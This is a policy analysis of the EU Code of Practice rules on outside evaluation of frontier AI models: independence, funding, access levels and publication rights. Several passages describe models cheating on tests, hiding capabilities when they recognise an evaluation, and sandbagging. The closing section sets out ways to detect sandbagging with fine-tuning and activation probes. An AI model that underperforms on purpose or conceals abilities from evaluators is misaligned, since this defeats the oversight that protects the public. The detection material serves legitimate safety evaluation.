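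The developer knows best when a model is stable enough to test, which is a good reason to let it choose the timing. This is a weaker reason to let it decide whether to test at all, and the companies that most need a check may be the least inclined to ask for one.

### Conflict of interest, and the evaluator's own

The most common argument for compulsory review starts from the provider's financial interest in releasing its model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that, at a workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The argument holds only if the provider's interest affects judgements that the evidence leaves open, such as whether a safety margin should be 10 points or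 15, and if the outside reviewer is free of that interest.

The first of these is plausible, although OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers do not always put commercial interest first. The second is more doubtful. Suppose an evaluation firm earns €3 million a year, half of it from one developer (the figures are invented). The firm could lose €1.5 million a year if it writes a harsh report, but it loses nothing by being lenient unless someone later discovers what it missed. Hiring this firm reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

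Making review compulsory helps a little when a developer dislikes an evaluator's findings, because the developer has to find another evaluator instead of abandoning review altogether. This protects the practice of evaluation more than it protects any particular evaluator, and it could reward evaluation firms with a reputation for leniency. The AI Office is therefore working on a way to score evaluators' independence as well as their qualifications.

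### Errors, blind spots and false reassurance

Outside testing can be valuable even if every company is honest. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in the original code, a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording, or a biased scoring method. Outsiders may also look for something the company hadn't thought of, as AISI did when it checked five leading models for cheating and found it in all five.

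How much a second test adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. In an invented example, a company's tests miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time, and so do an outside evaluator's. If the two fail independently, both miss it in only 9% of cases:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Now suppose that in 15% of cases the model recognises any test and hides the capability from everyone. For each team still to miss it 30% of the time overall, each must miss it in about 17.6% of the remaining cases. The chance that both miss it is then:

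0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176² ≈ 0.18

The second team still helps, but it leaves twice as many cases undetected as the simple calculation suggests. Evaluators who use the company's test questions or software are more likely to miss the same problems the company does, so the case for outside review is strongest when outside evaluators use their own methods.

A good evaluation result can also do harm if people read too much into it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), called independent evaluations critical for encouraging companies to improve safety, but considered the science "too nascent" for them to certify a system as safe. AISI published this before February 2025, and its tests have since become far more demanding. But it has also found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so the warning against treating a passed test as a certificate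 still holds. An external evaluation can be a good reason to delay a release, but it is a much weaker reason to approve one.

Testing also creates its own risks, as AISI's cyber evaluations showed. If the law leads many more organisations to do this kind of testing, some will have weaker controls than a well-funded government institute.

### Comparison and public trust

Providers test their models in different ways, which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare the models. An evaluator who tests several providers' models in the same way could give the Office a common measure.

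Making independent review compulsory would not be enough to make results comparable. If two providers hired evaluators who used different tools and scored refusals differently, the results would be no easier to compare than the companies' own. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of such evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum made a similar complaint a year later. Since then, the AI Security Institute has issued guidance on making evaluations comparable, including the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. If the AI Office wants to compare results, it needs evaluators who are independent and follow a shared method of this kind.

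Public trust is a weaker reason to make review compulsory. People have some reason to believe an evaluator with no stake in the product, and the first draft of the Code listed assuring outsiders as one purpose of expert testing. But under the final Code the public sees at most a summary, and may never learn what the evaluator had access to or what it advised. If outside review raises public confidence more than the evidence warrants, people are worse off than if they had remained sceptical.

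### Competition, delay and cost

The argument for compulsory review is that companies that now invite evaluators in voluntarily may stop once a rival can gain a month by skipping review. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs for two developers, in arbitrary units. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff.

| | B uses outside review | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses outside review** | 100, 100 | 70, 130 |
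| **A skips it** | 130, 70 | 90, 90 |

Company A earns more by skipping review whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and end up with 90 each, although each would have 100 if neither skipped. A rule that binds both gets them to the better result, so each company could support the rule even if it is unwilling to undergo review alone.

The argument depends on whether developers gain by skipping independent review. They may not gain if customers or insurers reward review, or if an accident hurts mainly the company that caused it. Leading developers still use outside evaluators, which suggests that they expect some benefit. A rule that applies only in the EU also leaves a gap, since a company can release a model elsewhere first and bring it to the EU after the review.

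The clearest drawback of compulsory review is delay. Under the Code, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, and a developer may consider a month a long time. Evaluators can shorten the delay by working alongside the company's own testers, but the model they test may then still change. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* reports that even AI Office officials, writing with independent experts, want evaluations to provide useful information about risk without burdening developers excessively.

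Testing in stages can limit the burden. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme in which quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to another one to two weeks of more careful work, and large jumps in capability lead to several weeks of testing by experts. The quick tests must be sensitive enough for this to work, because a dangerous model that they miss would not go on to the later stages. The institute described whether they are sensitive enough as an open scientific question.

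### Scarce evaluators and valuable secrets

Microsoft had a strong point in 2023 when it objected that there was too little expertise. Three years later, the AI Office selected 20 organisations with experience of high-quality evaluations for its workshop, and 19 took part. Taking part doesn't prove that an organisation is qualified for every risk or independent of every provider. Far fewer companies also need evaluators than under Parliament's version. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs say in their statement on a Future of Life Institute site that they drafted the Code assuming only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

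There can be enough evaluators in total but too few for one of the gravest risks, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If ten providers each release three models a year, and ten of these 30 models are exempt as similarly safe or safer, the other 20 need testing for each of the four specified risks, which makes 80 evaluations. Twenty organisations that can each do five evaluations a year have capacity for 100. But if only three of them can test for biological and similar weapons risks, they can do 15 of the 20 evaluations needed for those risks, and five models are not tested for them.

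Uncertain demand also contributes to the scarcity of evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that the field cannot reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models. A legal duty would give evaluators a reason to hire and train people, which voluntary contracts do not reliably do. In the early years, it is reasonable to exempt a provider that searched for an evaluator and found none. If many providers still rely on that exemption once the market has had time to grow, the duty will have failed in practice.

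Security is a different kind of objection because more money would not remove it. Good evaluators may need to see inside a model or use a version without its usual safeguards, and every additional organisation with such access is another target for thieves. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept the problem and examine ways to make deeper access secure. AISI limits information to named staff who need it and uses code names for companies and tests. Evaluators can also work on the provider's machines without holding a copy of the model's parameters. Security is therefore a reason to set strict conditions on access and exclude evaluators who can't meet them, but a weak reason to have no outside evaluators at all.

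### A public body instead

If private evaluators depend on the companies they test, the state could do the testing. Public evaluators don't rely on developers for contracts, and the AI Security Institute claims that state bodies have the advantage of access to secret intelligence about likely attackers. Public evaluators could also test every provider's models in the same way.

European support for public capacity to evaluate AI is growing. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisory group called on Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. The Commission already has the power to evaluate models itself,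 and its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure.

Staffing is the main obstacle to the Commission testing models itself. When the Code appeared, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and cited AISI as proof that a government can recruit from the leading companies if it pays unusually well and hires quickly. Companies may also be less open during pre-release testing if the tester can fine them. AISI has no regulation to enforce and presents itself as a constructive partner to developers. For now, it would be sensible for private evaluators to test most new models before release and for the Commission to test a selection itself. The Commission's tests would also show how often the private evaluators miss something.

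### What the audits of online platforms suggest

The EU already makes outside review compulsory for very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor examines compliance with the law's duties, including the assessment of systemic risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends measures, and the company must adopt them or explain within a month why it has not. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and a firm that has recently advised the company on the same matters may not audit it.

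In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, auditors recorded failures at some of the largest platforms, even though those platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. This counts against the view that a paid reviewer will always approve.

Critics have focused on who the auditors are and what they measure. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in 2021, when the law was still a proposal, that platforms could capture auditors they select and pay. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argued in 2024 that large traditional audit firms could bring standardised routines and tight timelines, which would crowd out deeper technical research. The early audits also relied in part on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks of compliance, because the law set broad duties with few settled ways to measure them. Auditors who rely on a platform's own benchmarks can more easily establish that it followed its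 risk assessment procedure than that the assessment was good.

The Commission's own investigations sometimes found breaches before the audits did. In July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, the Commission informed X of its preliminary findings on deceptive verification badges, advertising records and access for researchers. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

The comparison has limits. A platform audit covers a year of past conduct, while an evaluator under the Code tests a model, usually before release, and hands-on testing is harder to reduce to paperwork. But AI providers also set their own criteria, so an outside reviewer who only checked whether a provider had followed its Framework would face the same problem as the platform auditors.

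### When compulsion would be worth its cost

Outside review reduces harm only if several things happen in sequence. The provider has to have missed a serious flaw, the evaluator has to find it, and someone has to act on the finding. Suppose that 5% of new models have such a flaw, evaluators find it 40% of the time, and the provider fixes it in 75% of those cases. If an unfixed flaw causes €2 billion of damage on average, the expected benefit per model is:

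0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75 × €2 billion = €30 million

All of these figures are invented. If the evaluation and the delay together cost €20 million, the review is worth it. Because the factors multiply, one weak link is enough to reverse the result:

| Changed assumption | Expected benefit per model | Worth €20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €30 million | Yes |
| Evaluators find the flaw 20% of the time | €15 million | No |
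| The provider acts on 25% of findings | €10 million | No |
| 10% of models have a missed flaw | €60 million | Yes |
| The damage averages €500 million | €7.5 million | No |

The second row is a reason not to require review without adequate access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The third row matters because the Code gives evaluators no veto. A provider can receive an unfavourable report, explain it away in its Model Report and release the model, so the value of the review depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak explanations.

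Compulsory review also has to achieve more than voluntary review would. Its added benefit comes only from developers that would not otherwise have hired evaluators, while those that would have done so anyway add little to its costs. If the developers that would have gone without review are also less careful, their rate of missed flaws may be closer to the 10% in the table than to the 5%. On that assumption, the Act's silence matters most for providers that have not signed the Code, which are the most able to argue that their own tests are enough.

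The last row supports keeping the duty narrow. The potential damage is greatest for new frontier models, which are also the models providers have the least experience with. Microsoft read Parliament's 2023 text as requiring outside experts for every general-purpose model. Such a duty would impose similar costs on providers of models that could do far less harm, and would use up evaluators needed for the riskier ones.

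## Choosing an evaluator who is qualified and independent

Under the Code, the provider chooses the external evaluators who test its model, but Appendix 3.5 requires them to be qualified for the risk in question and independent of the provider. The Code describes the qualifications in some detail but defines independence in a single sentence, so providers, evaluators and the AI Office still have to work out which ties to the provider are acceptable.

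### From the search to the appointment

A signatory needs an outside evaluation for each systemic risk it has identified, unless the model is similarly safe or safer for that risk. One organisation can cover several risks, but a firm that specialises in computer security will rarely know enough about biological weapons. A signatory may therefore need more than one evaluator.

The search for an evaluator has to begin early. Samwald and colleagues don't define "early", but they give the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If choosing an applicant and signing a contract take another 15 business days (an invented figure) and the evaluation takes 20, the process lasts 55 business days, or 11 weeks. A provider can start before the model is finished because it already knows that it must assess the four specified risks.

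Evaluators are adequately qualified if they:

- have significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information security protocols;
- have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to them.

Appendix 3.4 lists signs of expertise for any team that evaluates a model, including a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use, and three years' work in a directly relevant field. These are only indications. A virologist with a PhD who has never tested a language model still lacks the evaluation experience that Appendix 3.5 requires.

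In the Model Report, the provider must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". The evaluator must also be independent, but independence is not one of those criteria. The provider must also describe the access and resources it gave the evaluator for the test, or have the evaluator tell the AI Office directly. The provider could meet both requirements without revealing the evaluator's fee or any other business between them, so the AI Office would have to ask for that information.

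If the provider finds no suitable evaluator, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation. It must show that it searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a risk tier begins at 60% success on a set of attack tasks, and a model scores 43%. A safety margin of 15 points brings the model to 58%, still below the tier. If the provider adds three points because no outsider has tested the model, it reaches 61% and needs the stronger safeguards. The Code gives no figure for this addition, but adding nothing would imply that an outside test does not reduce uncertainty.

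A provider could also make its search fail by offering a low fee or unreasonable contract terms. The Code sets no minimum standard for either. The AI Office can guard against this by asking to see the call, the applications and the reasons for each rejection. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the Office for help, which may include resources.

### What "independent" means in the Code

According to the Code's glossary, an independent evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions and making recommendations, which includes having contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

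The definition allows the signatory to pay the evaluator, since payment alone doesn't make the evaluator dependent. But it doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from the signatory before the evaluator counts as dependent, and it sets no waiting period for former employees. It also covers only ties to the signatory, so an evaluator that belonged to a rival developer could meet the definition even though it would have an interest in a harsh result.

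Evaluators have begun to write more detailed rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. One such policy is the *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, an American non-profit evaluator, last updated in November 2026. Transluce accepts money from AI developers, including for evaluations, but publishes what share of its revenue comes from them and their employees. It discloses free computing credits in any research that used them. Staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, can't evaluate that developer's systems.

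Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by the time of that update, and it received nothing from developers themselves in 2025. However, Anthropic employees donated 32% of its revenue that year from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees donated 6% from theirs, all without conditions. The Code's definition does not clearly cover such gifts, because an employee is not the signatory. But if the donors' wealth is largely in company shares, an evaluator's future income may depend on how well the company does. Disclosing the gifts lets readers judge this, but it doesn't remove the financial interest.

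Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its treatment of family and friends is too lenient. In a hypothetical example, the co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical.

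The Code has much the same weaknesses. A job offer doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent in the ordinary sense, and rules on past ties can't cover the hope of future access. Even an evaluator with no shares, debts or relatives in the industry has a reason to be lenient if the provider decides who returns to evaluate its next model.

### The AI Office's proposal to score evaluators

The AI Office wants to make the Code's criteria more precise. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss what providers should require of outside evaluators. At the online workshop on 15 July, the Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and the necessary evaluation skills, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial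 or operational influence.

The 19 organisations present responded positively to the proposal but also raised questions and concerns. According to the European Commission, they suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. It described the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

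Those two criteria need clarification because both are matters of degree. A fee of €500,000 might be 2% of one evaluator's income and 60% of another's. If the criterion limited income from one provider to, say, 20%, many new evaluators would fail it with their first large contract. As for management ties, a provider's executive on an evaluator's board is a clear problem, but it is harder to judge how much a former executive on an advisory committee matters.

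How the Office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria. Suppose it gave up to ten points for qualifications and ten for independence, and added them. An evaluator with nine points for qualifications and three for independence would tie with one that scored six on each. That would conflict with the Code, which requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent. The Office could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each criterion and using the total only to compare evaluators that meet both minimums.

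Some of the participants were probably commenting on rules the Office would later use to score them. They know best which criteria are workable, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet. Critics such as Bak-Coleman and AI providers would have different interests, and the Office should hear from them too before it finalises the scoring rules.

### How long should a past tie count?

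The Commission has a separate test for the experts it appoints to evaluate models on its behalf, and the July workshop did not cover these experts. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) concerns independence from any AI provider, not only the one under evaluation. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider its own earlier appointments of the expert, presumably because an expert could come to depend on the regulator as well.

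Each expert must submit a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This makes it harder for a provider to remove an evaluator just because it finds them too strict. The Commission may also dismiss an expert if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

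The Future of Life Institute considered the draft of this test too weak. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) wrote on the institute's behalf that its focus on contracts missed research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies that assess medicines and food, and proposed stricter limits. The final regulation added the declaration of interests that Uuk had found missing, but kept the 12-month minimum.

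| Rules | Past ties | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | None named | None | The evaluator must not depend on the signatory |
| Commission-appointed experts | Contracts with any provider | At least 12 months | The Commission takes them into account |
| European Medicines Agency | Employment in the pharmaceutical industry; other rules cover consultancy and strategic advice | Three years for employment | Restrictions on serving as an expert |
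| European Food Safety Authority | Employment, investments, research funding and other interests | Five years | The expert must declare them |
| Uuk's proposal, after 2 August 2028 | Conflicts of interest involving any provider | 12 months | Automatic exclusion |
| Uuk's proposal, after 2 August 2028 | Ties to the provider under evaluation | 12 to 36 months | Considered, but not necessarily disqualifying |

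The periods are not directly comparable, because the food authority's five-year period is for declaring interests and is not a ban. An engineer who left an AI developer 20 months ago might now want to evaluate its newest model. The Code doesn't address this past employment. The Commission could consider it, since the 12-month period is only a minimum. Under Uuk's proposal, the Commission would have to consider it, and a rule like the medicines agency's would restrict the engineer's role.

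In December 2026, a three-year ban would exclude anyone who had worked for a developer since December 2023, including many of the people who know how companies train and test current models. Uuk acknowledges that such people are scarce and would impose no restrictions based on past ties until 2 August 2028. This goes too far in one respect, because someone could leave a developer and start evaluating its model for the Commission within days. A better compromise would allow recent employees to evaluate other companies' models but not their former employer's.

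Uuk's stricter proposals would bar experts from having current ties to any provider, including through close family members, and from taking a job with one for 12 months after their appointment. The 12-month rule addresses the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story, which even a complete record of past interests would not show. It would also make the work less attractive, so the Commission would probably have to pay more. Neither the Code nor the final regulation contains such a restriction.

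### An evaluator with free computing credits

A hypothetical firm wants to test a provider's new model for cyber offence. It earns €3 million a year, including a €450,000 fee from this provider. The provider also gives it €1 million in computing credits, of which it uses €200,000 to test the model and the rest for its own research. Three of its staff have PhDs in computer security, and many other evaluators use a test it designed.

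The firm is qualified for this risk if its information security is good and it agrees to protect the provider's secrets. It isn't qualified to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so the provider needs another evaluator for that.

Independence is harder to judge. The fee is 15% of the firm's income, and the firm could probably survive without it. The credits for the test are not a problem, because the Code requires the provider to supply enough computing power. The other €800,000 in credits amounts to a subsidy. If it counts as income, the provider supplies €1.25 million of the firm's €3.8 million, or about 33%.

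The credits may also create operational dependence. If the firm's research runs on the provider's computers, the provider could stop it by refusing to renew the credits. It wouldn't have to threaten to do so, because the staff would already know the risk. The firm should therefore not count as independent under the Code while this arrangement lasts. A policy like Transluce's would require the firm to disclose the credits where it used them, but disclosure alone wouldn't remove the dependence, as the Code requires.

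Article 3 would raise the same doubt more directly if the Commission wanted to appoint this firm. The contract falls within the 12-month period, and the credits look like shared resources. The Commission could still let the firm evaluate this provider's model, but it would need a very good reason.

The provider and the firm can fix much of this. The provider could limit the credits to the test and pay the fee on fixed dates, whatever the result. To continue its research, the firm would then have to find €800,000 elsewhere, which is more than a quarter of its income. If it can't, becoming independent will mean giving up some of the research that makes it a good evaluator.

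### Who should select and pay?

Leading companies admit that paying their own evaluators is not ideal. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation, which gives outsiders access comparable to an employee's over a longer period. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it considers pooled or government funding preferable. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

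On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set stricter conditions. AI companies should not own or govern their embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Its position under the Code is less clear, because a large consultancy might not depend on one client's fees but could depend operationally on a tool that its staff use every day. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR and SecureBio as further evaluators, so the company doesn't rely on Accenture's judgement alone.

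If evaluators were paid from a common fund, their income would not depend on any one provider. Suppose, for illustration, that ten providers needed a total of 80 evaluations a year at €250,000 each. The fund would then need €20 million a year, or €2 million per provider. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

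However, a fund changes little if each provider can still choose a lenient evaluator, so who chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays. The fund could draw an evaluator at random from a list of evaluators who are qualified to assess the risk and have no conflicts of interest. Appendix 3.5 does not prevent signatories from agreeing to appoint whoever is drawn.

The regulator could also choose and pay the evaluator, which would remove the provider's influence over both decisions. But evaluators might then hesitate to contradict the authority that hires them, and it would be harder to distinguish a provider's own risk assessment from the Commission's enforcement. More generally, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

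### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from a different industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. To guard against dishonesty, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, limited firms to three consecutive years at the same factory, and could revoke a firm's certification for false reports.

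These safeguards did not work well. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had never taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random;
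- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

In the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Under the new system, such false readings were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

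Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were more accurate under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from attracting honest auditors. This is a reason not to rely only on rules about who may be an evaluator, such as waiting periods and declarations of interest. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

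The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a factory could still have bribed an auditor it hadn't chosen. The trial is therefore only weak evidence for a common fund alone, but stronger evidence for one combined with random selection and checks.

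### How far the trial applies to AI

AI providers have the same basic conflict of interest as the factories of Gujarat, but the size of the effect found there can't be carried over to AI. Nobody knows how often paid AI evaluators give misleadingly favourable results, and there is no evidence that they invent results, as the auditors apparently did. If providers' influence made 5% of AI evaluations too lenient, an 80% reduction would improve only four in every 100 evaluations. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

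AI evaluations are also harder to check than the pollution audits in Gujarat. Engineers there could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a few days later and treat the result as the truth, but a second AI evaluator may miss the same ability as the first. Paying evaluators for agreement could even do harm. If one evaluator found a rare and dangerous ability that the second missed, a formula like the one in Gujarat would treat the discovery as an error. The AI Office should therefore use repeat tests to find careless work, and examine the reasons for any disagreement before it penalises anyone.

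Repeat tests could still be a useful deterrent. If the Office had a random fifth of evaluations repeated, a firm that carried out five a year would have a 67% chance of at least one check:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Random selection would be harder with few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, and one has a conflict of interest while another is fully booked, only one is available. That evaluator may also need months to build a working relationship with the provider, whereas a pollution auditor visited a factory for about one day in each of three seasons. A fund could start with cyber evaluations, if more firms are qualified for them, and let providers choose their own evaluators for rarer specialities until the market grows.

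Equally good evidence would also be hard to obtain for AI because there are few models to test. If 20 new models a year needed outside testing, an invented figure, a trial with 473 models would take more than 23 years. The AI Office will have to decide how evaluators are chosen and paid long before then, but it could begin by recording who chose and paid each evaluator and comparing those records with the results of repeat tests.

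## Access, time and freedom to publish for outside evaluators

Even a qualified and independent evaluator will learn little from two days of testing, or from a version of the model that refuses every dangerous request. The Code therefore requires signatories to give evaluators access, information, time and other resources, and it protects some evaluators who publish their findings. Most of these commitments depend on the words "adequate" or "appropriate", which providers have interpreted very differently.

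### What evaluators should get before release

Appendix 3.4 applies to every team that evaluates a model for a signatory, inside or outside the company. The signatory must provide:

- adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results;
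- enough time, which for most risks and test methods means at least 20 business days;
- other resources, including computing power, staff and engineering support.

Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A "helpful-only" version, which the provider hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, removes most of that doubt.

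Twenty business days can be too short for an evaluation if the model changes partway through. In a hypothetical schedule, an evaluator spends five days adapting its tests to the new model, eight running them, three repeating runs that failed for technical reasons, and four analysing the results. If the provider replaces the model with a newer version after 12 days, the evaluator can use the remaining eight to run the tests again, but has no time to repeat failed runs or analyse the results. It then has to report on a version that nobody will use or submit results it hasn't checked. Charnock and colleagues recognise this problem and note that a model may change a good deal in the weeks before release.

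According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rule, the signatory also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. A company that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

### Access and publication after release

Measure 3.5 requires outside scrutiny to continue once a model is on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both where it exists. It must also publish the criteria it uses to select applicants. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a provider could try to argue that two are enough for a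 model with a hundred million users.

The signatory may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access in retaliation for testing the model or publishing what they find, a protection that ordinary customers lack. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the signatory learns of a finding. It can do so for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

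Six weeks is a reasonable time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it. The exception is harder to oversee, because a flaw that helps people make weapons may be dangerous to describe for as long as it exists. The provider is the first to judge whether a flaw is that dangerous. An evaluator who disagrees can publish and risk losing the protection, or ask the AI Office to intervene.

The 30-day limit applies to access after release. Evaluators who test a model before release work under a contract, and the Code doesn't give them an equivalent right to publish. They see the most, but may therefore be less free to publish their findings than evaluators who get access after release, unless their contract contains a similar limit.

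### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026 because nobody had defined "appropriate" access in practice. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators get, and combine these into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a helpful-only version, safety filters on or off | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
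| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability the model gives each possible next word | Also product settings and a detailed account of the provider's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (how changes to its parameters would change its output) | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

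The levels correspond to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result.

Treating AL1 as the minimum is generous to providers. The Code requires model evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art, so if the best test for a danger involves further training, an evaluator who can't train the model lacks adequate access. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. It makes more sense to base the access level on the question the evaluator has to answer than on how new the model is.

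### Is the model underperforming on purpose?

One such question is whether a model is sandbagging. Suppose that a model solves 48 of 100 attack tasks, that its provider's risk tier begins at 60, and that an evaluator suspects the model held back. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

At AL1, the evaluator can run the same tasks on the helpful-only version. If that version solves 49, refusals don't explain the low score. The evaluator can also read the model's reasoning on the 52 tasks it failed and look for an unexplained drop in score from earlier versions. A passage in which the model plans to fail would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but finding nothing would not rule it out, because a model may not write down its reasons.

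At AL2, the evaluator can train the model on worked solutions to similar tasks and test it again. Suppose the score rises 17 points, to 65. To check whether the training taught the model something new, the evaluator gives the same training to a comparable model. If that model gains only four points, most of the first model's rise probably reflects ability it already had. The provider should then treat the first model as having reached the tier, whether it held back on purpose or the first test was poor at bringing out its ability.

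The word probabilities available at AL2 can reduce the number of runs needed. An evaluator who sees only the answers must run a test thousands of times to rule out a very low success rate. With the probabilities, a single run shows how likely the model was to choose the right option in a multiple-choice question. This doesn't work for an attack that takes thousands of steps, because the model can reach the goal in too many ways to count.

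AL3 allows the evaluator to investigate intent. It can tell the model to fail some tasks and try its best on others, record the activations, and train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Suppose the probe flags 90% of deliberate failures and 5% of honest ones. If all 52 failures were honest, it should flag two or three. It flags 20. The number of deliberate failures, x, then follows from:

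0.9x + 0.05(52 − x) = 20, so x ≈ 20

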